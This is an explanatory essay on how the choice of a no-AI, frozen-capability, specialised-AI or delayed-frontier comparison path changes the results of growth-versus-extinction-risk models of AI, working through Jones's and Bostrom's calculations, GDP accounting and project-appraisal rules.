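# Choosing the comparison path for slower AI: no AI, today's models spreading, or the same frontier later

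## What a comparison path is and why the models need one

Growth-risk models are economic models that compare two possible effects of artificial intelligence on one scale: much faster growth in living standards, and some chance that AI kills everyone. Economists use them to work out whether fast AI progress is worth a given chance of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used two such models to find when society should continue with rapid progress and when it should stop. A later example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), takes its title from the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe and examines how much of that risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth.

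Whether fast AI is worth it depends on what happens without it, because the gain from fast AI is the difference between the two futures. The course of events without fast AI is the comparison path, which economists also call the counterfactual or the baseline. Models compare it with the full-speed path, which is AI progress at the pace people expect without any deliberate slowdown.

The choice of comparison path can matter more than anything in the AI future itself. Suppose AI goes well and consumption per person grows 10% a year, the rate Jones assumes for successful AI. Americans consume about $40,000 a head today, so after forty years the figure would be about $2.2 million. Here is the same future against two alternatives:

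- AI never contributes anything and consumption grows 2% a year. It reaches about $89,000, so the AI future is some 25 times as rich.
- The same AI arrives two years late, with 2% growth until then and 10% afterwards. Consumption reaches about $1.9 million, so the AI future is about 17% richer.

The 2% is the US growth rate over the past 150 years. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, real income per person in the United States doubled over the past forty years, while 10% growth would multiply it more than fifty times over the same length of time.

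Someone might accept a small chance of extinction for the gain in the first line. The gain in the second line is far smaller, and AI that arrives two years late can still kill everyone, so a planner there has to decide how much *extra* risk to accept for getting AI two years sooner.

Forecasts that leave out extinction also need a comparison path. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade, which range from 0.1% to 30%. Some forecasters reported only the addition, so the article had to assume a baseline growth rate, 2%, to put their forecasts on the same chart as the rest.

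### The basic terms

Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. It has no agreed unit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an index that runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given date.

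Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms, households and tasks. Korinek and colleagues distinguish it from capability. In their model, a task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is a single piece of that work, such as reviewing one contract. Diffusion is the share of instances, within the tasks AI affects, that people do with AI. For mid-2026 they put the affected tasks at 14% of the total and diffusion at 10%, so people use AI in roughly 1.4% of all instances in the economy. The share of American firms using AI was higher, at 18% in late 2025, but a firm counts as a user even if it tries AI on very little of its work. If every model stopped improving tomorrow, fuller use on the same tasks could still raise the share of instances done with AI from 1.4% to 14%. The 14% is itself probably low, because it comes from observed use of one company's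 model and excludes tasks where use is thin.

In Jones's main model, existential risk means only the one-time probability that every human dies when society adopts the AI. Other papers define it differently. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive, so Gan's and Jones's percentages describe different events. Jones also makes a contestable value judgement by treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's odds are the same. Jones concedes that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lead to more caution.

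The main output of Jones's model is a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which fast AI is still better than the comparison path. Besides growth, the cutoff depends mostly on three inputs.

The mortality rate is the share of people who die in a year. Jones assumes a rate of 1% without AI, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years, and considers the possibility that AI halves the rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger reduction. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 years. Lower mortality weighs heavily in these models because its benefit and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life, or, as Jones puts it, "in the same units."

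Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, net of births, plus a 1% death rate, so a benefit forty years away counts for about 45% of the same benefit today. Bostrom warns against double-counting the risk of death. If a model already includes a mortality rate, its discount rate should cover only the preference for having good things sooner.

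Utility curvature, written γ, is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Jones values a year of life at consumption *c* with a standard formula:

*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)*, or *ū + log c* when γ is exactly 1.

The utility of being dead is zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and total well-being stays below *ū* however rich people become.

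The forty-year example shows how strong this effect is. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life in America today is worth six years of consumption. On a scale where today's year is worth 6, a year of life at the end of the example is worth 10.0 with fast AI and 6.8 with ordinary 2% growth if γ = 1. If γ = 2, the figures are 6.98 and 6.55. At γ = 2, a 25-fold difference in consumption therefore becomes a difference of about 7% in well-being, and the 17% advantage over a two-year delay becomes less than 0.1%. Extinction would still eliminate the whole 6.98. This is why economists who assume a high γ tend to get cautious answers from these models, unless they also assume that AI lengthens lives.

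### Four candidates

The four main candidates for the comparison path differ in what happens to capability and diffusion, and in whether advanced AI (general-purpose and far more capable than today's) ever arrives.

| Comparison path | Capability | Diffusion | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI path | AI contributes nothing | None | Never |
| Frozen-capability path | Stays at today's level | Today's models keep spreading | Not while the freeze lasts |
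| Specialised-AI path | Improves in particular fields; general-purpose frontier systems stay at today's level | Today's general models and the new specialised tools both spread | Not while the restraint on general-purpose systems lasts |
| Delayed-frontier path | Reaches the same levels as at full speed, some years later | Today's models spread in the meantime; better ones follow late | Yes, some years late |

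Jones uses the no-AI path, as do Korinek and colleagues, although their model has no catastrophe. In their extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 than in an economy without AI that grows 2% a year. Gan's model has a very pure form of the delayed-frontier path, in which a lab can start late and then reach every milestone exactly the same number of months behind its full-speed date. Jones's paper does not model delay, and waiting for safer AI is among the considerations it says it leaves out.

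Real events could easily fall between the rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scenario in which progress continues but slows, because current training methods work poorly for things like continual learning and physical tasks, and investors lose interest as returns fall. By 2030, AI is comparable to a useful assistant. Capability keeps growing on this path, but it isn't set to reach the full-speed frontier by any particular date. Nobody has chosen this slowdown, so it would be odd to model it as the result of a policy. The scenario is more useful as a reminder that the full-speed path is also a forecast, and that a deliberate slowdown gives up less than it seems to if progress was going to slow anyway.

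Each row of the table describes a course over time, and looking at a single year can mislead. In the example, the economy without AI and the one that gets AI late are identical at the end of year two, so an economist who looked only at that year could not tell them apart. The full-speed economy is then 17% richer than both. By year ten, it is more than twice as rich as the economy without AI. It is still 17% richer than the delayed one, and that gap stays the same for as long as both grow at 10%.

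A snapshot of year forty also misleads because it leaves out everyone who died before then. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over a two-year delay. Fast AI would not have saved all of them, because new treatments take time to develop and to reach patients. But AI that arrives after someone has died cannot help them, and a model includes that loss only if it tracks deaths year by year.

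A usable comparison path therefore has to specify how incomes grow and how many people die each year. It also has to include the risk of catastrophe, because no path is safe. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories" and compares it to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but the sensible comparison is with the patient's prospects without surgery, which also get worse with time. Without advanced AI, on Bostrom's account, people go on dying of disease and old age, and the risk of catastrophe from other powerful technologies probably rises. One can doubt how large that last risk is, but a model that leaves it out assumes it is zero.

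### The question at the end of 2026

When Jones published the paper in 2023, the choice between continuing and stopping was a reasonable starting point. The practical argument has since moved to how fast to continue. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, said on 30 November 2026 that it had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January for safety and security reasons. Anthropic's existing models are still in use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same passage argues for slowing down. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that at the slower pace "progress will still seem fast".

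Others want much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours a pause as soon as possible, followed by an internationally agreed slowdown of many years. Some authors call for a global ban on advanced AI, and pressure for new restrictions is growing in Washington. These proposals differ enormously in cost and duration, but all would start from an economy in which firms already use capable models. Slower AI therefore no longer means no AI, and a model that equates the two wrongly counts benefits that people would get anyway as benefits of fast AI.

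## Comparing fast AI with a world without AI

Nobody expects a world without AI any more, but economists have good reasons for starting from the no-AI path.

Comparing fast AI with a world without AI captures AI's whole contribution. Every other path includes some AI, so comparing against it requires guessing which benefits people would have had anyway. The comparison with no AI can also show that fast AI is worse than other paths. If fast AI is too dangerous to be preferable to no AI, it is also worse than any path that is better than no AI, such as one where today's models spread safely. Showing that fast AI is better than no AI settles much less, because another path could be better still.

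The no-AI path also has far more data behind it than the alternatives. Income per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. An economist can project a path without AI by extending that trend. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI models stopped improving for ten years, so any figure for that path involves more guesswork.

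Finally, the path suits a choice that society makes once and cannot revisit, such as a permanent ban. It may also suit people who would rather wait. In the conclusion of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has reduced the risk. But at some point the risk may stop falling, "and then calculations like those in this paper apply." Waiting longer would then gain nothing, and the only remaining choice would be whether to adopt the technology at all.

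### Jones's cutoff, step by step

The calculation comes from the second of the two models in Jones's 2023 working paper. The figures below are also from the working paper, and the journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, now and in the future, and gives later years less weight. Without AI, consumption per person grows at a rate *g₀* and a share *m₀* of people die each year. With AI, the rates are *g_ai* and *m_ai*. But on the day society adopts AI, there is a probability δ that everyone dies. If *U(g, m)* is the planner's total for a given growth rate and mortality rate, AI is worth adopting when

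*(1 − δ) × U(g_ai, m_ai) > U(g₀, m₀)*

The risk cutoff δ* is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

*δ\* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_ai, m_ai)*

The cutoff is the gain from AI divided by the value of everything that extinction would destroy. The comparison path affects the cutoff only through *U(g₀, m₀)*, and the cutoff is lower when life without AI would be better.

To put numbers on this, set today's consumption and population to 1. For any γ above 1, the total is then

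*U(g, m) = ū / (r + m) − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (r + m + (γ − 1)g)]*

where *r* is the 1% discount rate, net of births. The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone had unlimited consumption from the first day. The second is a deduction because consumption is in fact limited, and it gets smaller as growth gets faster.

Take γ = 2. Jones values a year of life today at 6, which makes *ū* equal to 7. Mortality is 1% with or without AI, so *r + m* is 2% and the first term is 7/0.02 = 350 on both paths. Only the deduction differs:

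- Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year. The deduction is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325.
- With AI, it grows 10% a year. The deduction is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7.

The cutoff is therefore an extinction risk of 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, so a planner with these values would adopt AI at a 4% risk and refuse it at 6%.

Jones also tries a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The deduction disappears, the total is 350, and the cutoff rises only to 7.1%. Infinite wealth justifies so little risk because ordinary growth already achieves 325 of that 350. In this model, people on the no-AI path get steadily richer forever, and at γ = 2 most of the benefit of being rich comes early.

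Longer lives make much more difference. If AI halves mortality to 0.5%, the first term rises from 350 to 467, the total with AI is 458, and the cutoff is 29.0%. Faster growth accounts for very little of that, since halved mortality with ordinary 2% growth would give a cutoff of 25.8%.

Jones's results for three values of γ are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
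|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The top row is close to γ = 1, where the totals are 350 without AI and 550 with 10% growth. So extra growth remains valuable no matter how rich people already are. In that case, a singularity would be worth any risk short of certain annihilation. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1.

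The cutoff also depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones gets from studies of how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. These studies typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption. Someone who valued a year of life at twelve times consumption would lose more from extinction but gain no more from growth, so at γ = 2 the cutoff for 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%.

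Jones finds that whether caring more about the distant future makes a planner more cautious depends on how AI affects mortality. He lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45% in the singularity case with γ = 2. If AI doesn't change mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91%. The planner's total discounting, including deaths, is then 0.05% a year with AI and 0.55% without it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much as the future without it.

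I would not put much weight on that 91%.

Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster permanently. In a second example, where the same number of people are born each year and the planner does not discount, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still enormous but well below 91%.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom asks a simpler question about people who are already alive: would launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, raise or lower their life expectancy? The choice is between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, if the launch goes well, they have 1,400. If the launch carries a probability *x* of killing everyone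 at once, it raises life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This is Jones's calculation with years of life in place of well-being. The break-even risk is one minus the value of the future without AI divided by its value with AI. Because 40 years is a small fraction of 1,400, the break-even risk is about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

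In a reply to readers, Bostrom admits that he picked the 1,400 figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but even 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90%. Discounting matters far more. In the simple model, a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as one today. If people discount future years at 3%, Bostrom's medium case later in the paper, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

One reader objected that the model would equally justify killing 97% of humanity now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The paper states that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions."

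Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is not satisfied with this kind of answer. He calls Bostrom's decision to consider only people alive today "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies the numbers seem to support. The criticism is partly fair, because Bostrom's abstract describes an "optimal strategy" for developing AI, which many readers will take as advice. But it is a criticism of how Bostrom presents the work, and the arithmetic is correct for the question Bostrom asks.

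Few people are asking whether to build advanced AI quickly or never build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In a comment that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about extinction, writes that anyone who thinks people worried about extinction want humanity to "literally never build AGI" hasn't been paying attention. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Bostrom agrees that the real decision is probably about timing, and most of his paper deals with when to launch.

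Comparisons with "never" also tend to assume that nothing else will improve much. Another reader called the choice between superintelligence and no hope of progress "a terribly false dichotomy", arguing that less general technology could also make people healthier and wiser. When others asked about medical research, Bostrom answered that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but that progress has been slow so far.

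Suppose it sped up, and people without superintelligence could expect to live another 80 years instead of 40. In the simple model, which gives the headline figure, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. The objection matters much more with 3% discounting, which is more realistic, because the break-even risk would then fall from 44% to 28%.

### Taking AI out of the economy

In both models, an economist can describe the world without AI in a line or two. Constructing it from actual data is harder, because the data already include the effects of AI. By August 2025, 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States used generative AI (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*). Companies were also spending heavily on data centres, which counts towards GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition,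 were in use well before that, so an economist also has to decide which software to remove.

The obvious method is to subtract AI spending from growth. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, did roughly this for the first half of 2025. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP but 92% of its growth, and that without it the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

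Furman warned against reading the 92% figure as a description of America without AI. Data centres compete with everyone else for capital and electricity. Without the AI boom, he reasoned, interest rates and power prices would probably have been lower, and other parts of the economy would have grown more. In "very rough terms", that extra growth might have replaced about half of what the boom contributed, which would make the boom responsible for something like 46% of growth instead of 92%.

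The 92% is the share of measured growth that falls into certain categories of spending. A comparison path needs the causal effect of AI, which is the difference between actual growth and the growth the economy would have had without it. The national accounts don't measure that difference. If AI had never existed, the money, engineers and chip factories behind it would have gone to other uses, though probably not equally valuable ones.

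Even the accounting share is hard to pin down. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign server, the purchase adds to investment and the import cancels it out. Furman's figure covers only the investment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, bring together public data on the boom, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their estimates after imports:

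- In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports and only 0.14 points after them.
- In the first quarter of 2026, it contributed about 0.73 points after imports, out of total growth of 2.1%.

Other estimates differ even more. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. James Knightley of the bank ING calculated that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, using the broadest definition of that investment and ignoring imports. The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that one can learn little about a world without AI from a single share.

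Furman's correction makes AI's effect smaller than its accounting share, but the effect could also be larger. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* calls the Federal Reserve economists' figures a "mechanical decomposition" that leaves out efficiency gains in other industries and extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. This extra spending could be large. According to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stayed flat in 2026. A fall of around 7% in the S&P 500 share index between June and December would be enough to cause that. Share prices depend partly on hopes for AI, so without AI the US would probably lose some of this spending as well.

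More basically, these figures and the growth-risk models describe different things. Today's GDP figures mostly capture the building of data centres, while Jones's 10% growth is about what AI might do for production over the following decades. Soto and colleagues explain that firms usually invest in and adopt a new general-purpose technology first, and measurable productivity gains come later. A country could spend heavily on data centres and gain little from them, or gain a great deal long after the building boom has ended.

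Using the accounting share can considerably change the cutoff, the highest acceptable risk of human extinction. If an economist took Furman's 0.1% as the permanent growth rate without AI, the cutoff in Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth from AI would rise from 4.9% to 11.5%. Using the first quarter of 2026 instead, and subtracting 0.73 percentage points from 2.1%, gives growth of about 1.4% without AI and a cutoff of 6.2%. The acceptable risk should not depend this much on which quarter's investment figures the economist uses.

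Jones's choice of 2% avoids this problem because nearly all of the 150-year record predates modern AI. But in February 2026, Jones raised a weakness of using a long average. Perhaps growth stayed at 2% only because great inventions kept arriving, and would have slowed without them. AI may be the next of these inventions. Jones considers this pessimistic but possible.

If so, growth without AI would be lower than the trend. If it were 1% a year, and growth with AI were still 10%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 7.3%. In the scenario Jones describes, however, AI only keeps growth at 2%, and the cutoff would be 2.6%. An economist who assumed that growth without AI would follow the historical trend would see 2% growth on both paths, miss this gain, and conclude that this kind of AI was not worth any risk.

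## The error of comparing AI with the present day

On every path without AI described so far, people keep getting richer, even if only by 1% a year. It is easy to forget this and compare a future with AI to life today. People who do this hold today's incomes, death rates and technology constant and credit AI with every later improvement. Nobody expects conditions to stay constant without AI, because most of the causes of ordinary growth would remain.

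### The rule in project appraisal

Economists who appraise public projects have a rule against this mistake. They must compare what would happen with the project to what would happen without it, and never compare conditions before and after it.

Suppose a government subsidises an industry that produces £100 million of goods a year. Ten years later the industry produces £130 million, but it would have reached £120 million without the subsidy. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole £30 million increase to the subsidy, which caused only £10 million of it. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, calls the £20 million that would have come anyway "deadweight" and the £10 million "additionality".

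The manual calls the future without the project "business as usual", which "does not mean doing nothing". People and organisations keep pursuing their aims with the money and tools they have. In a world without AI, drug companies would still look for drugs and engineers would still improve batteries.

The UK government warns that if officials exaggerate the costs and risks of business as usual, their proposal will look better than it is, and if they understate them, it will look worse. Both mistakes occur in arguments about AI.

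The 2026 edition, dated 5 February, is the one in force because the UK government has withdrawn its predecessors. Circular A-4, the US equivalent, directs agencies to measure a regulation against the world as it would be without it. The version in force dates from September 2003. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 revision and reinstate the earlier text, which the office did in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

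### Jones's first model

The static present appears in a respected growth-risk model, the first of the two in Jones's working paper. A planner has an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year while it runs, but each year of running it also carries a risk δ of killing everyone. (In the cutoff formula, δ was a one-time risk.) The planner's only decision is how many years, *T*, to run it. Expected well-being per person is

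*e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ*

where *g* is the growth rate with AI and ρ is the discount rate. The first factor is the chance of surviving, and the rest is the value of living forever at the level of consumption that AI has produced. To keep things simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately. Survivors then consume the same amount "forever after".

So consumption grows only through AI. A planner who never turns the AI on leaves everyone at today's standard of living for good.

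In the model, a planner keeps running AI as long as a year's growth is worth more than that year's risk of extinction. A year of life today is worth six years of consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so the planner runs it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops when it is worth ten. At γ = 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. At γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster with income, so the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, even the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the planner never starts.

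In Jones's model, society has to choose between AI risk and having any growth at all, as the economist Tom Houlden (2024) pointed out in a post that borrows Jones's title, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In Houlden's version, consumption grows 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk of extinction from 31% to 14%.

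That case has 10% growth with AI, a 1% annual risk, a γ of 1.01 and a discount rate of about 5%. (The starting figure is 37 years instead of 40 because γ is slightly above 1.) Houlden also spreads the risk and the growth over time, but that change alone would leave the answer at 37 years. Ordinary growth accounts for the whole fall, and at γ = 1, where the arithmetic is easiest, one can see it work in two steps:

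- A year of AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, because consumption would have risen 2% anyway. The planner therefore stops when a year of life is worth eight years of consumption instead of ten. This cuts the run from 40 years to 20.
- Extinction now destroys a future in which people would have kept getting richer. With a 5% discount rate, this makes a year of life worth another 0.4 years of consumption from the outset, and the run falls to 16 years.

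The second effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which made no difference in Jones's version. At 2%, the run falls to 10 years. At 1%, the future without AI is so valuable that the planner never turns the AI on.

Houlden calls the overall effect of adding background growth "pretty modest", which is fair if AI is extremely productive. With 30% growth from AI and the other inputs unchanged, the time the planner would run the AI falls only from 68 years to about 62. But the effect is hard to call modest with 10% growth from AI and γ = 2. Without background growth, the planner would run the AI for four and a half years. If consumption grows 2% a year anyway, the best choice at any discount rate below 7% is not to run it at all.

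In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the post's separate results on the best length for a pause. The error does not affect these figures.

Jones built the first model to show how much utility curvature matters, and it remains useful for that. But it would be a mistake to quote its 40 years, or its 33% risk, as an estimate of how much danger society should accept for the sake of AI.

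### Zero growth in the second model

In Jones's second model, which produces the risk cutoffs, consumption grows 2% a year without AI. Setting that growth to zero shows how much assuming a static present would distort the model's results.

At γ = 2, the future is worth 341.7 with AI and 325 without it, which gives the cutoff of 4.9%. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, the future without AI would be worth 300, and the cutoff would be 1 − 300/341.7, or 12.2%. A planner who compared AI with today would therefore accept an 8% risk of extinction, even though that risk is above the 4.9% cutoff found by comparing AI with the trend.

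Relative to today, the AI future is better by 41.7, of which ordinary growth would have provided 25. In the language of the UK manual, 60% of the apparent benefit is deadweight. The share varies with utility curvature:

| γ | Cutoff with 2% growth without AI | Cutoff with no growth without AI | Share of the apparent benefit that is deadweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 44.2% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12.2% | 60% |
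| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 73% |

Comparing AI with a static present overstates its benefit by the largest proportion for planners who care least about great wealth. These planners get most of the benefit from the first few doublings of income. Growth of 2% a year would also provide those doublings, one every 35 years, but the comparison counts them all as benefits of AI.

Even a singularity doesn't escape the problem. At γ = 2, its cutoff is 7.1% against the trend and 14.3% against today.

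These calculations also show why appraisals should report both futures in full. The UK government advises officials against setting business as usual to zero and presenting only differences from it, mainly because that makes the options harder to understand. When the model includes extinction, the difference alone is not enough to make a decision. At γ = 2, AI improves on the trend by 16.7, but the risk that gain justifies also depends on the 341.7 that extinction would destroy.

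Assuming a static present causes a smaller error if AI also halves the death rate, because most of the benefit then comes from longer lives. At γ = 2, the cutoff is 34.5% with no growth and 29.0% with ordinary growth.

Death rates have their own trend, but the no-AI path in Jones's second model still holds the death rate at 1% forever, however rich the world becomes. That rate is generous, since it implies a life expectancy of 100, which no country has reached, but it leaves no room for medicine to improve further without AI. Suppose instead that ordinary medical progress lowered the rate to 0.8%. If the fall happened at once, a crude stand-in for gradual improvement, the cutoff would drop from 29.0% to 20.8%. That is a bigger change, in percentage points, than removing income growth altogether would cause. The trend in mortality therefore matters more than the trend in income for anyone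 who thinks AI's main benefit is longer life.

### Pay cuts and smaller pay rises

Comparisons over a few years can go wrong in the same way, as Korinek and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 show. In their extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would be without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34% higher.

The first figure means that cognitive workers' pay would be 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, not 11.5% lower than it is now. Pay would have risen without AI. If it had risen 1.7% a year, cognitive workers would earn about 5% less in 2030 than in 2026. They would earn only about 2% less than in 2024, because two more years of trend growth would offset part of the loss. Everyone else would earn about 43% more in 2030 than in 2026.

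Mistaking the 11.5% for a cut from today's pay overstates the harm AI does in the scenario. But reporting the 5% fall as AI's effect understates that harm, because workers have also lost the pay rises they would otherwise have had. The measured fall also depends on the starting year, even though AI's effect on wages in 2030 is the same whichever year is used.

In milder scenarios, comparing future pay with today's can hide the loss from AI entirely. Korinek and colleagues find that cognitive pay grows more slowly with AI than without it in all three of their scenarios. If cognitive pay ended up 3% below its no-AI path, and the trend were again 1.7% a year, cognitive workers would still earn almost 4% more in 2030 than in 2026.

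The wording of forecasts often makes this confusion hard to avoid. Korinek and colleagues write in their summary that GDP "rises by 8 percent" by 2030 in their middle scenario, but in the body of the paper they explain that GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. An economy growing at an ordinary 2% a year would get 8% bigger between 2026 and 2030 without AI, so a reader who took the summary literally could conclude that AI had contributed nothing. With that trend growth included, GDP would rise by about 17%.

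### Trends that get worse

In most of these examples conditions are improving, so assuming they would stay as they are today makes life without AI look too bleak. The same mistake makes it look too good where conditions would deteriorate without AI.

The risk of human extinction may be such a case. Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, and he thinks superintelligence might reduce it, for example by helping to counter new bioweapons.

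Even a small background risk of extinction can greatly raise the acceptable risk from AI if AI would remove that background risk. Jones observes that an annual risk of extinction enters these calculations in the same way as an annual risk of dying, so one can add the two. Suppose that without AI there is a 0.1% chance each year that something else kills everyone, and that AI would remove this danger entirely. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff nearly doubles, from 4.9% to 9.6%, because the 0.1% risk would otherwise recur every year for as long as humanity survives.

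If AI leaves the background danger unchanged, the cutoff stays at about 5%. So the argument depends on AI making the world safer from other threats, and the opposite is at least as easy to imagine. An AI that can counter bioweapons can probably help someone design them. The 0.1% is only an illustration. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk of extinction from technologies that don't yet exist, and Bostrom's claim that it will rise is a judgement about where technology is heading. But assuming that the risk stays at today's level is also a forecast, and modellers should present it as one.

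### Forecasts that already include AI

The obvious alternative to a static present is a projected trend, such as an official forecast, but official forecasts already include some of AI's effect. Bodies such as the US Congressional Budget Office project growth over the coming decade to predict the economy that governments will actually tax and spend in, so a good forecast includes any productivity gains AI is likely to bring. Even if forecasters don't add AI's effect deliberately, some of it enters the forecast through recent data.

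If the forecast used as the no-AI path already includes growth from AI, the comparison understates AI's benefit. Suppose the official forecast is 2.3% growth a year, of which AI contributes 0.3 points. Using 2.3% instead of 2% as growth without AI lowers the risk cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9% to 4.4%. The effect is small because AI's assumed contribution is small, but it would be larger if the forecast included more growth from AI. If the forecast were the full 10% growth that Jones assumes, the two paths would be identical and AI would appear to be worth no risk.

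A forecast like this describes something closer to the full-speed path. Business as usual, which the UK government defines as what happens "if current arrangements continue", is also closer to that path, because current arrangements in AI include companies training ever more capable models. For an official considering a law to slow AI down, fast AI is therefore business as usual and the slowdown is the project being assessed, whereas growth-risk models usually treat AI as the project.

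An economist can call either future the project without changing the comparison, as long as both are projections. But the law's effect on AI also has to be realistic, and a law that only delays new models does not produce a world without AI. The with-and-without rule excludes the static present but does not determine which of the four comparison paths to use.

### When today is the right comparison

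Comparing the future with today is a reasonable way to describe how people will experience the change. An office worker in 2030 will know what she earned in 2026 but not what she would have earned without AI. If her pay has fallen 5%, she may struggle with a mortgage she took out on her old salary, and telling her that the loss is 11.5% when measured against a world without AI won't help. People whose pay has risen a little may be content even though it would have risen more without AI. Politicians need these before-and-after figures to predict the reaction to AI, but they need the comparison with a world without AI to judge whether AI caused the change.

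Today's level also matters where there is a fixed threshold. For example, whether a family can afford enough food depends on its actual income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and a government planning unemployment benefits has to pay for all of them, including those who would have been out of work anyway.

Growth-risk models can also use the present as a unit of measurement. Jones sets today's consumption to 1. This doesn't require the future to resemble the present, because consumption can then grow from 1 at whatever rate the path requires.

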